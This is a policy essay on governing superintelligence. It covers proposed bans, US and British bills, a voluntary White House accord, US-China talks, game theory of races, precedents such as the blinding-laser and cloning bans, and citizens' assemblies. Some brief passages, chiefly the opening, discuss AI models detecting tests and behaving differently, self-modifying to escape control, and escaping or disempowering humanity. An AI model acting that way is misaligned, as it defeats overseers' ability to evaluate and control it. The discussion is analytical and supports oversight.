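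The panel would also have to decide what counts as evidence that a system will stay correctable. Passing tests would not be enough, since a capable model may detect a test and behave differently. A stronger case would start from a theory of why the system stays correctable that also predicts, before any testing, how weaker systems will behave. Well-funded outsiders would then have to try repeatedly to make those weaker systems escape control, and fail. This would still not be proof, because a theory that holds for weaker systems might not hold for a much more capable one.

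Bengio goes further and wants scientists to work out how to design AI systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether by accident or through misuse. Few useful machines could meet that standard. For example, a humanoid strong enough to lift a patient out of bed could also hurt the patient.

The words "will be done" make the first condition harder to meet, because scientists might agree that superintelligence can be built safely without agreeing that a particular company will do so. The consensus would therefore have to cover a named developer's plans and the people supervising it, which is a judgement about institutions as much as about science.

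An elected parliament is the obvious body to certify public buy-in, but no parliament represents everyone whom a superintelligence would affect. A campaign group is a poor substitute. Aguirre complained that no developer had asked humanity for permission and said that his institute had, but it had polled only Americans. A company's survey of its own customers would be no better. Whoever asks the public should also wait for the scientists' verdict, because people who agree before they know the risk have not given informed consent.

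### Vagueness and permanence

One objection is that nobody could enforce a sentence this vague. Even the institute's own definitions differ: the Statement defines superintelligence as outperforming all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but the press release requires only "most" of them. A system that beat every human at 60% of tasks would be superintelligent only under the press release's definition. Supporters can fairly answer that a petition sets a direction and legislators write the definitions, but this postpones the hard part, which is deciding on a definition.

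Another objection is that the ban would never end. If Dean Ball is right to doubt that anyone could prove superintelligence safe without building it, nobody could meet the first condition. Requiring "broad" consensus also gives a sizeable minority of scientists a veto. A supporter can reply that the ban would last only until scientists know how to make superintelligence safe, and that research on controlling weaker systems would stay legal and could help them find out. That reply is reasonable if such research can answer the question, but nobody knows yet whether it can. A law could at least specify who certifies that the conditions are met, how much agreement is enough, and that the ban must be reviewed every few years.

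### Bills in Congress and in Britain

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It is the American bill closest to the Statement, but it would prohibit superintelligence permanently, with no conditions for lifting the ban. A later Congress could repeal the law without a scientific consensus.

Sanders and Casar have described the systems their bill would ban in two ways. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their press release, which appears in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". A prosecutor could plausibly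 argue that GPT-6 Astra already meets the summary's wording. The argument would be harder under the press release, because Astra would have to outperform people, not just match them, in most domains. Courts would apply the text of the bill rather than either description, but a small change in wording could decide whether existing products are legal.

Both versions also cover AI capable of disempowering humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government. Neither mentions a body, so a humanoid robot could remain legal while the model that plans its tasks became illegal.

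The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy an advanced system. Scientists would advise the department, which would monitor frontier models throughout their existence and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. The maximum prison sentence would be 20 years, which the sponsors compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which presumably means the government would dissolve them.

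Two other bills would act less directly. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. It would have the government test and study advanced systems. According to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the testers would have to assess systems that could match or exceed human cognition in most domains, work alone for long periods and modify themselves to escape human control. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI.

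| Bill | What it would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Study systems approaching superintelligence | No floor debate by June 2026 |
| Data Center Moratorium Act (March 2026) | Stop new data centres until Congress passes safeguards | Referred to the Senate Commerce Committee |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (September 2026) | Ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI and then license it | Introduced on 23 September |

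None of these is likely to pass soon. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gives the ban little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on milder rules. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. In late November Representative Yassamin Ansari was still urging her colleagues to ban superintelligence before 2027.

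Some people inside the industry support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed it because superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the present course. Their support is evidence that insiders worry too, but they are too few to show how common that worry is across the workforce.

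The data-centre bill may appeal to more voters. Voters from both parties showed their opposition to unchecked construction in November's midterm elections, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). But many of them object to noise and pollution, and could drop their opposition if a company built a quieter data centre. A moratorium would also stop data centres that handle hospital records, not just those that train frontier models.

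In Britain, the Conservative peer Lord Holmes introduced a bill in March 2025 to create an AI authority. The bill did not mention superintelligence, and it lacked the government support that private members' bills usually need to pass. By the end of 2025, ControlAI had persuaded more than 100 British parliamentarians to support binding rules for the most powerful AI systems. Their support put pressure on the government but did not produce a law.

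### The White House accord

President Trump chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, he and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign.

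The one-page accord has four layers of control. Each company monitors its own models for dangerous abilities, including during training. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. A committee of independent board members oversees the other three layers. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or set a common testing method.

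Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. It also sets no level of ability at which a company must stop. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the principle behind it, that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The developers therefore still decide the limit, as they do under their own safety policies. The signatories accept that it "may make sense" to turn the four steps into law later.

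The accord has had some visible effect, since OpenAI's November agreements with outside evaluators plausibly satisfy its third layer. The accord would do little about robots. Elon Musk signed for xAI but not for Tesla, which he also runs and which is developing a humanoid called Optimus.

On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. The order also set a deadline of 28 November for a proposed federal definition. If the definition covers AI in general, the term will officially include programs that sort job applications, and American officials will need another name for the systems that Sanders and Casar want to ban.

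### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The presidents of the United States and China have discussed AI at all three of their meetings in 2026. During Trump's visit to China in May, they agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September, the two countries said the dialogue would include an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents, according to both official accounts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing called it the "AI Dialogue".

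Trump and Xi Jinping went a little further in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions and not to let AI start major military operations by itself (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The understanding limits AI's autonomy without restricting how intelligent it can become.

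The US-China agreement is also very loose. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of it in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, and that they still have to decide which operations are "major" and how much human participation is enough. Without a standard for participation, an officer who approves a machine's target list in two seconds could count as involved.

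Trump also announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details. The leaders planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

The incident channel could become useful sooner. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. One likely trigger is an AI agent that breaks into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. It would presumably also cover an intruder taking control of household robots in both countries.

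Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a long-running US–China military forum on safety at sea as a model for talks on AI. They find that such talks can last if the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit in practice. A channel for AI incidents meets these conditions much better than a ban on superintelligence would.

Meanwhile, the United States and China continue to compete. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Two American views of the competition give governments no reason to stop. Bessent considers an American lead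 the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and Chris McGuire, a former US security official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

### The United Nations

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly decided to create an independent scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members assess the evidence on AI and are supposed to inform policy without prescribing it. The Dialogue is scheduled to meet in Geneva in July 2026 and in New York in 2027. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI and have no power to forbid anything.

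The panel is the closest thing yet to an international body that could certify a scientific consensus on superintelligence. It would need a new mandate for this and access to companies that are mostly American. China wants the UN to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" that would stifle the technology. Without American consent, the panel could publish doubts about a frontier model but could not stop the model's release.

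MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements by Chinese officials, including Premier Li Qiang's 2025 call for a global framework "as soon as possible". MIRI's researchers drafted the treaty with compute caps, so the institute had a reason to pick encouraging statements. It is also easier for a government to support a global framework than to accept inspectors in its own country.

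### When two countries would both race

A simple model from game theory shows why two governments might fail to agree on a limit that would benefit both. Suppose countries A and B each choose whether to race for superintelligence or hold back. The invented numbers below show how much each country values each outcome, with A's value first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
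| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here both governments believe they could control a superintelligence. If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So A prefers to race whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. Both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise alone to hold back doesn't help, because each country gains by breaking it.

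Now suppose both governments accept that a superintelligence might cause a disaster that would hurt both countries, whoever built it. This risk lowers each country's expected payoff by d whenever at least one of them races.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0 − d, 5 − d |
| A races | 5 − d, 0 − d | 1 − d, 1 − d |

If B holds back, A should do the same when 3 is more than 5 − d, that is, when d is greater than 2. Mutual restraint is then stable, because neither country gains by breaking it alone. But if B races, A does better by racing too, since 1 − d is more than 0 − d. A race is also stable, so the outcome depends on whether each country trusts the other to hold back. If d is 3, A should hold back only if it thinks the chance that B is secretly racing is below 50%. If d is 2.5, that chance must be below a third.

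A country could do better by holding back even if its rival is racing. This would happen if a second racer made a disaster so much more likely that joining the race raised the expected loss by more than 1. Each country should then stop without waiting for the other.

Verification does different work in the two tables. When d is above 2, the countries already want to hold back together, and inspections mainly reassure each that the other is doing so. In the prisoner's dilemma, inspections also have to deter cheating. Suppose that inspectors catch a cheat with probability q before it finishes, that the project then stops, and that the cheat pays a penalty f. Cheating is worth

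5(1 − q) + (3 − f)q

on average, compared with 3 for holding back. With a penalty of 3, cheating stops paying once the chance of detection is above 40%. With a penalty of 0.5, the chance has to be above 80%. With no penalty, only certain detection removes the advantage. Inspectors also have to arrive in time, because a cheat who has already built a controllable superintelligence may no longer fear a penalty.

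Some AI company leaders talk as if they were in the second situation. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if other companies and countries paused too, and Dario Amodei said something similar a month later, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. These statements are only mild evidence, because someone in a prisoner's dilemma would also want everyone else to stop. Willingness to accept costly or embarrassing inspections would be stronger evidence.

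The tables cover only two countries, and a third that raced alone could ruin an agreement between them. They also treat d as known, but governments disagree about it, so scientific evidence that changed their estimates could help a treaty as much as better inspections.

### The ban on blinding lasers

Governments have sometimes banned a technology before it spread. In October 1995, after years of pressure from Sweden and the International Committee of the Red Cross, states meeting in Vienna adopted the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons. A Chinese state company was offering one such weapon, the ZM-87, at arms fairs that year, and the US Army was developing a laser that could damage eyes. The Army cancelled its project that October. China joined the treaty in 1998 and the United States in 2009.

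The negotiators banned the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, but not powerful lasers in general. They defined blindness as vision of 20/200 or worse on an eye chart, measured with both eyes. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, even if the lasers sometimes blind someone by accident. Countries may not transfer the banned weapons, but the treaty does not forbid research, production or storage, and it has no inspectors.

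No army is known to have used such weapons on a large scale since then. The treaty is probably part of the reason, but armies also had little temptation to use them, because they have many other ways to stop enemy soldiers. In the first table's terms, racing alone was worth hardly more than holding back.

Defining a ban by a machine's intended purpose could work for certain robots. A government would not need to measure robots' intelligence to forbid humanoids designed to injure people. This approach would not work for superintelligence, because nobody would design such a system to disempower humanity. The danger comes from the same general ability that makes it useful. A ban on use alone would also come too late if people could lose control of the system during development. After an attack with a blinding weapon, doctors can recognise the victims and the world still has time to respond,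 but there might be no time to respond after a superintelligence escaped.

### The ban on cloning people

Most countries that prohibit human reproductive cloning, the creation of a baby as a genetic copy of another person, did so through their own parliaments. The birth of Dolly the sheep, announced in 1997, had made human cloning seem possible. In November 2001 a British court ruled that existing law did not cover cloned embryos, and within three weeks Parliament made it a crime to place one in a woman's womb, with a maximum sentence of ten years. Placing an embryo in a womb is a clear physical act that a court can identify, whereas an AI model might pass human ability one task at a time, with no comparable moment that legislators could specify in a law.

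Nobody has shown that a cloned child exists. The company Clonaid claimed in 2002 to have produced one but never offered proof. The United States has no federal law against reproductive cloning, which suggests that bans are only part of the reason. The procedure is also dangerous. Dolly was the only live birth from 277 attempts, and a doctor who tried it on people would risk severe harm to the child and the end of their own career. The technique has improved since Dolly, and in January 2018 Chinese scientists reported the birth of two cloned monkeys.

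The comparison between human cloning and AI is weakest when it comes to rewards. A cloned baby would give a country no military or economic advantage, whereas companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI because they expect enormous returns. Each cloned child would also require a nine-month pregnancy, while a developer can copy a finished AI model in minutes.

The attempt to ban human cloning worldwide suggests that broadening a ban can make it harder to pass. France and Germany proposed a UN treaty against reproductive cloning in 2001, when hardly any government defended the practice. The United States, Costa Rica and others wanted the treaty also to ban cloning embryos for medical research, which Britain and several other countries allowed. The negotiations failed, and in 2005 the General Assembly adopted only a non-binding declaration, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions.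 Sanders and Casar have similarly combined a ban on superintelligence with a pause on all advanced AI, and a legislator who would vote for the ban alone may vote against the two together.

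## Decisions by citizens

The Statement on Superintelligence calls for "strong public buy-in" before anyone lifts a ban, but it doesn't specify how to find out whether the public agrees. A government could call a citizens' assembly, a group of residents chosen by lot who hear evidence, deliberate and vote on recommendations. It could also commission a deliberative poll, which measures how people's opinions change once they have studied a subject, or hold a referendum. No government has yet used any of these methods to decide how intelligent machines may become, but universities have tried assemblies and deliberative polls on other questions about AI.

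### How a citizens' assembly works

In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland spent two weekends discussing AI at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes each step.

Switzerland's Federal Statistical Office gave the organisers 7,000 randomly selected addresses, and 734 people filled in a questionnaire about AI. Of these, 177 were interested and free on all four days. The organisers then drew the participants from these volunteers, adjusting each person's chances so that the final group would resemble the population in age, sex, education and political views. People with university-level education made up 44% of those who answered the questionnaire, 49% of the volunteers and 37.5% of the final group.

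Weighting can't correct for everything. Only about one in 40 of the people invited volunteered and was available, and people who give up two weekends to talk about AI probably care more about it than those who ignored the invitation.

On the first weekend, the participants heard and questioned experts and met two members of the national parliament. They worked in small groups and sorted their concerns into eight clusters. On the second weekend, they reduced these to five issues, wrote proposals for each and debated the proposals together, voting when they had to choose between them. An editor changed the wording on a large screen while everyone watched.

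Governments do not always have to respond to citizens' proposals. In the German-speaking region of Belgium, the parliament must debate the recommendations of its citizens' assemblies and give reasons if it rejects any. No Swiss authority had such a duty towards the 40 participants, because a university had invited them. EPFL describes their proposals as a working basis "intended to inform" academic, institutional and political reflection.

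### What the Swiss participants proposed

The participants wanted a federal office for AI, secure funding for research, a tax on AI providers that cause lasting job losses, a label for works made by humans, and a task force against cybercrime. EPFL counts 20 proposals, but its English translation lists 19.

None of them concerns machines that surpass humans. The closest passage is in the preamble, which sums up participants' closing remarks. Under the motto "AI, good servant, bad master", the participants call for limits on how far AI systems may decide by themselves. This is a limit on autonomy, as in the SIENNA workshops and at the Potsdam conference on care robots.

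The omission is surprising, because 63% of the 734 people who answered the questionnaire were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. More were worried about hacking (81%) and fake or misleading content (77%). The participants chose their own issues, so the omission is some evidence of their priorities, but it does not show that they would accept superintelligence. They were also writing proposals for Swiss society and politicians, who have little power over a laboratory in California.

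The questionnaire shows the same mismatch between who people want in charge and who could impose a limit. When asked who should be mainly responsible for governing AI, 31% chose the Swiss government, 7% international organisations and 6% technology companies, while 27% did not know.

### Deliberative polls and referendums

The political scientist James Fishkin began developing deliberative polling in the late 1980s and held the first such poll in Britain in 1994, according to Colorado Politics (2026). A random sample of people answer a questionnaire, discuss the subject in small groups, question experts who disagree with each other, and then answer the questionnaire again. They don't have to agree on recommendations, so a minority has no reason to give way for the sake of a joint text. The second set of answers is an estimate of what the public would think if everyone had the same time and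 information as the participants.

Fishkin's Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford University held a deliberative poll on AI in October 2025, described in *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. The poll brought together 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. The researchers compared them with control groups of 273 and 67 people.

The control groups matter because opinions can change for reasons other than deliberation. Suppose support for a rule rises from 50% to 62% among the participants and from 50% to 54% in the control group. The news, or chance, might explain the four-point rise, which leaves about eight points as the effect of deliberating. Chance also tends to produce larger differences when groups are smaller. If opinion is roughly evenly split, the final answers of the two national groups have to differ by about nine percentage points before chance becomes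 an unlikely explanation, and those of the Colorado groups by about 18.

The participants discussed the Colorado Consumer AI Act, which covers algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people, for example in workplaces, health care and housing. It does not cover generative AI, which produces text or images. The poll was therefore about how companies may use these algorithms and who is liable for them, so it cannot show whether Americans would accept a machine more intelligent than humans.

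Stanford researchers have also held deliberations in countries that most surveys on AI leave out. According to Stanford FSI's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, representative samples in Turkey, Saudi Arabia, India, Nigeria and South Africa viewed AI agents positively but wanted control over their interactions with them. They were less comfortable when an agent completed tasks by itself without showing them what it was doing. Europeans have asked for similar control over robots, which is mild evidence that the wish for control is not limited to rich Western countries.

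A referendum gives every voter a say, and its result can have the force of law. But most voters spend far less than four days on the question, and they usually have to answer yes or no.

| | Citizens' assembly | Deliberative poll | Referendum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Dozens to a few hundred people, chosen by lot | Usually hundreds, in a random sample | All voters who turn out |
| Preparation | Days of evidence and discussion | Usually a day or a weekend | Up to each voter |
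| Result | Joint recommendations | Opinions before and after | A yes or a no |
| Usual legal force | Advice, sometimes with a duty to respond | None | Binding in some countries |

### Values, emergencies and thresholds

In *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) considers four tasks a government might give an assembly. To see how they differ, suppose an intruder breaks into a data centre that plans the movements of a million household humanoids.

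Before anything like this happens, a citizens' assembly could decide how much risk people will accept in return for help at home. Xiyue thinks assemblies are exceptionally well suited to such questions, because the questions are about what a society wants and participants can take their time.

Finding out how the intruder got in is a job for engineers because it has to happen fast, requires specialised knowledge, and involves details that might help other attackers.

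Officials may then have to decide within minutes whether to disconnect every robot, including those supporting a person's weight. An assembly cannot meet that quickly, but it could have set limits in advance on what officials could do. For example, it might have allowed them to disconnect robots for two days without the owners' consent, as long as each robot first finished any movement that someone's safety depended on.

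Afterwards, an assembly could review whether the officials had acted legitimately. Xiyue again considers citizens well suited to this, since they would compare the officials' actions with norms that society had accepted beforehand.

This division of work seems sensible, but it is harder to apply to a limit on intelligence. Citizens would say how much risk is acceptable, and experts would turn the answer into a technical threshold. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) gives a reason to doubt that these two steps can be separated. It describes intelligence as a "thick" concept, meaning that anyone who calls behaviour intelligent both describes it and judges it to be good. A definition of human-level AI therefore includes a view about which abilities matter, even if its writers present it as purely technical.

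OpenAI's charter, for example, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Unpaid care for an ageing parent doesn't count towards this standard. Some researchers leave physical tasks out of their definitions, while others include a test by Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to enter an average American home and make coffee. If physical tasks are left out, a planning model could reach human level before any humanoid can make coffee in an unfamiliar home. Today's frontier models can't meet a definition that includes Wozniak's test unless someone connects them to a capable robot.

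An even more basic choice is whether intelligence includes judging which goals are worth pursuing. The usual definition leaves this out. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that this leads towards obedient machines that cannot question their designers, while another definition might lead to machines that can object. Many citizens would find machines that object alarming, since citizens have consistently asked for a human to have the final say. Others might want a care robot to refuse an abusive order from its owner. Engineers have no special authority to make this choice, and the paper argues more broadly that what kind of intelligence is worth building is a political and social question.

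A reasonable compromise is to divide the work of setting a threshold between citizens and experts. A citizens' assembly could decide whether physical work counts, which humans the machine is compared with, and whether testers should give it the tools it will have in real use. Experts would then choose the tests and set the score. They should explain their choices to the assembly, which could object if the result didn't match what it had asked for.

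The compromise is harder to apply when experts disagree about the risk itself. Suppose an assembly accepts a 2% chance of disaster, but one group of scientists estimates the chance at 1% and another at 10%. Citizens cannot settle which group is right, but they can decide in advance which estimate to use. They might choose the most cautious credible estimate or the median. That choice determines who bears the burden of proof, so it is a question of values, although someone would still have to judge which estimates are credible.

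### Whether ordinary people know enough

Limited technical knowledge is a good reason not to ask a citizens' assembly to diagnose a software fault, but a weaker reason to exclude citizens from questions of value. Critics often object that a hairdresser or a bus driver cannot learn enough about AI in four days to vote on its future, but most members of parliament, who vote on AI laws, are not computer scientists either.

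A citizens' jury in Brussels faced a different problem, which was that nobody had built the AI system it was deliberating on. The imagined system would decide which households keep their electricity during a shortage. Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026), in *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, report that the jurors repeatedly asked how the system would work, what data it would use and how it would reach decisions. Because the system didn't exist, the researchers couldn't give definite answers. The jurors produced seven general principles on matters such as fairness, safety and privacy, which resembled the lists that experts write.

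An assembly on superintelligence and its experts would face the same difficulty. The assembly could give more useful answers about systems that already exist, such as a humanoid that a supplier can update overnight, or about the conditions a developer must meet before building the next model.

Some questions also suit a jury better than others. Pop Stefanija and Heyman list the usual criteria, which include a real problem, difficult trade-offs, a conflict of values and no easy yes-or-no answer. "Should robots be allowed to become more intelligent than humans?" involves a conflict of values, but it is worded as a yes-or-no question. "Under what conditions, if any, may a company build a machine that outperforms people at most tasks?" would give an assembly more to discuss, and the words "if any" would still let it choose a permanent ban.

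### Who chooses the question and the experts

Early in the planning, the researchers told the Brussels jury's facilitators to discourage discussion of whether to use AI at all, since the jury was part of a research project on AI. One juror noticed and wrote afterwards, "Your process has a lot of bias on a lot of different levels." To their credit, Pop Stefanija and Heyman published this about their own jury, but other organisers may be less frank. An assembly on superintelligence that could discuss only how to build it safely would already have assumed that it should be built.

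The experts can also narrow the discussion. In Brussels the jurors heard a computer scientist and a legal scholar, but nobody from the local groups that already share energy. The jury also became too small to represent the city well, though it could still hold a good discussion. The organisers selected 20 people, paid them and held the eight-hour sessions at weekends, but only 14 came to the first session, 12 to the second and nine to the third.

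The Swiss assembly had a much lower dropout rate, and its participants rated EPFL's team 9.8 out of 11 for neutrality. But a professor from the EPFL AI Center gave the main introduction to AI, and one resulting proposal was for lasting public funding for AI research, with EPFL among the possible recipients. On average, participants also viewed AI more favourably afterwards. This does not prove that anyone steered them, since people may simply come to like a technology more as they learn about it. A sceptic would still want to see the same exercise run by an organisation with nothing to gain.

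A similar conflict of interest appears in Scotland. *Governing the Future* (2026), from the Edinburgh Futures Institute at the University of Edinburgh, calls for a standing citizens' assembly on AI with the university as its institutional partner. The university announced the results in June under the headline *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI, says report* (2026).

The recommendation came from a one-day event in March with 99 people from government, health care, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public. They attended as representatives of different parts of public life, unlike the members of a citizens' assembly. They sat at 13 tables, and each table wrote three policy actions on cards, which the organisers grouped on a wall. Several tables independently asked for a standing assembly, but the university wrote the final recommendations and proposed itself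 to run the assembly.

In the Edinburgh discussions, too, participants largely took AI development for granted and repeatedly asked on whose terms it should happen. A standing assembly would suit Xiyue's division of work, because the same institution could set norms before an incident and afterwards review what officials did. It would be less useful for setting a limit on intelligence if its organisers excluded the question of whether to develop AI.

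Companies commission deliberations too. Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI* describes one for Meta, in which 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should interact with people. A company can learn a lot this way about what its customers will tolerate. The forum on AI agents described in Stanford FSI's *People Shaping AI* involved several companies, which reduces the influence of any one sponsor. But developers share an interest in keeping some questions off the agenda.

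Organisers can guard against capture by having critics and developers jointly approve the briefing materials, letting participants call their own witnesses, and publishing the instructions to facilitators. The Belgian region goes further by letting a permanent council of citizens choose the topics.

### Advice that a government can ignore

A government can reject or weaken a citizens' assembly's proposals even when the assembly does its work well. In 2019 and 2020, a convention of 150 French citizens drew up proposals to cut greenhouse gas emissions. Xiyue cites it as an example of citizens turning a long-term target into concrete policies while weighing social justice. President Macron had promised to pass on the proposals "without filter", but he rejected three of them straight away, and the government and parliament weakened many others.

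Making an assembly's decisions binding would solve this problem, but voters could not remove members who made a disastrous choice, because members do not stand for election. Some people might accept that. Lukensmeyer (2026), in *Democracy in Practice*, examined participatory projects in California; Bowling Green, Kentucky; and Fort Collins, Colorado, and found Americans ready to accept what deliberative bodies decide. But three American cases are weak evidence for giving an assembly power over a technology that might kill people who never agreed to the risk.

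Ireland has combined citizens' assemblies with referendums. In 2017, 64% of the members of one assembly voted to recommend that abortion be legal regardless of the reason. A parliamentary committee studied the assembly's recommendations, and in 2018 two-thirds of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. In 2024, however, voters rejected by large majorities two constitutional changes on family and care, subjects that had come from a later assembly. The government had altered that assembly's wording, which may explain part of the result.

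This sequence has clear advantages for setting a limit on machine intelligence. The assembly could work out the conditions, parliament could write them into a law, and voters could accept or refuse it. A government could at least promise beforehand to answer each recommendation publicly by a fixed date.

### People outside the country that votes

If Americans voted to allow superintelligence, people in Kenya and Peru would share the danger without having had a vote. Connected by Data's *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence* sets out five ways to involve citizens across borders:

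- citizens review the results of AI summits and scientific reports;
- an independent global assembly deliberates on AI;
- groups around the world hold separate dialogues on the same subject;
- many people contribute through an online process that combines their views;
- organisers of other deliberations add AI to their agenda.

Reviewing scientific reports would probably be the quickest option to start, because the UN already has a scientific panel on AI whose findings citizens could examine. However, they would be responding to an agenda set by scientists and diplomats. Separate dialogues would reach more people in their own languages, but someone would have to combine the results and could leave out some disagreements. An online process could be larger still, though it would favour people with a good internet connection. Adding AI as a topic to existing deliberations would cost little,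 but a group that met to discuss hospitals might spend little time on superintelligence.

A global citizens' assembly comes closest to consulting all of humanity. If it had 100 seats allotted by population, about 18 would go to India, 17 to China and four to the United States, where most of the leading developers are. That seems fair if everyone bears the risk equally. But with so few seats, the US government would be unlikely to accept the result as binding, and the assembly would have no means of enforcing it.

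### Counting "strong public buy-in"

Even a perfectly run vote needs a rule for what counts as approval. Suppose three countries hold a referendum on whether to lift a ban on superintelligence, and every voter takes part.

| Country | Voters | In favour | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 million | 55% | 33 million |
| B | 30 million | 40% | 12 million |
| C | 10 million | 70% | 7 million |
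| Together | 100 million | 52% | 52 million |

The ban ends if a simple majority of all voters is enough. It stays if the rule requires two-thirds, because those who want to end it are almost 15 million votes short. It also stays if every country has to agree, because most voters in B want to keep it. Under a double majority, which requires most voters and most countries, the ban ends, because most voters in A and C want to end it. Switzerland uses a similar rule for changes to its constitution, counting cantons instead of countries.

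Each rule gives power to different people. Under a simple majority, A can often decide the result alone because it has more voters than B and C together. If support in A fell from 55% to 51% and opinion elsewhere stayed the same, the total would drop to 49.6% and the ban would stay. If every country has to agree, just over 5 million people in C could block the other 95 million.

A 52% majority is hard to call "strong" support, especially when the losing side would have to share a risk of death. A two-thirds rule fits the word better, but the result would then depend heavily on how the question is worded. If 52% voted to lift an existing ban on superintelligence, the ban would stay. If superintelligence were already legal and the same people voted on whether to ban it, only 48% would be in favour, so it would stay legal.

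Turnout also matters. If only 60% of voters took part and 52% of them voted in favour, about 31% of the electorate would have approved. If a fourth country with 50 million voters were affected but not asked, the original 52 million supporters would be about 35% of everyone entitled to a say. More than 46% of the fourth country's voters would have to agree for a majority across all four.

An assembly or an ordinary poll could not settle a question this close. If organisers drew 40 people at random from the three countries, there would be roughly a one-in-three chance that most of them opposed lifting the ban, even though 52% of the public supported it. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so it could not reliably distinguish 52% support from a tie. An assembly would be more useful before the vote, to recommend how large a majority to require and whose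 voters should count. It would best do this before the first polls are published, because after that each side will know which rule would let it win.
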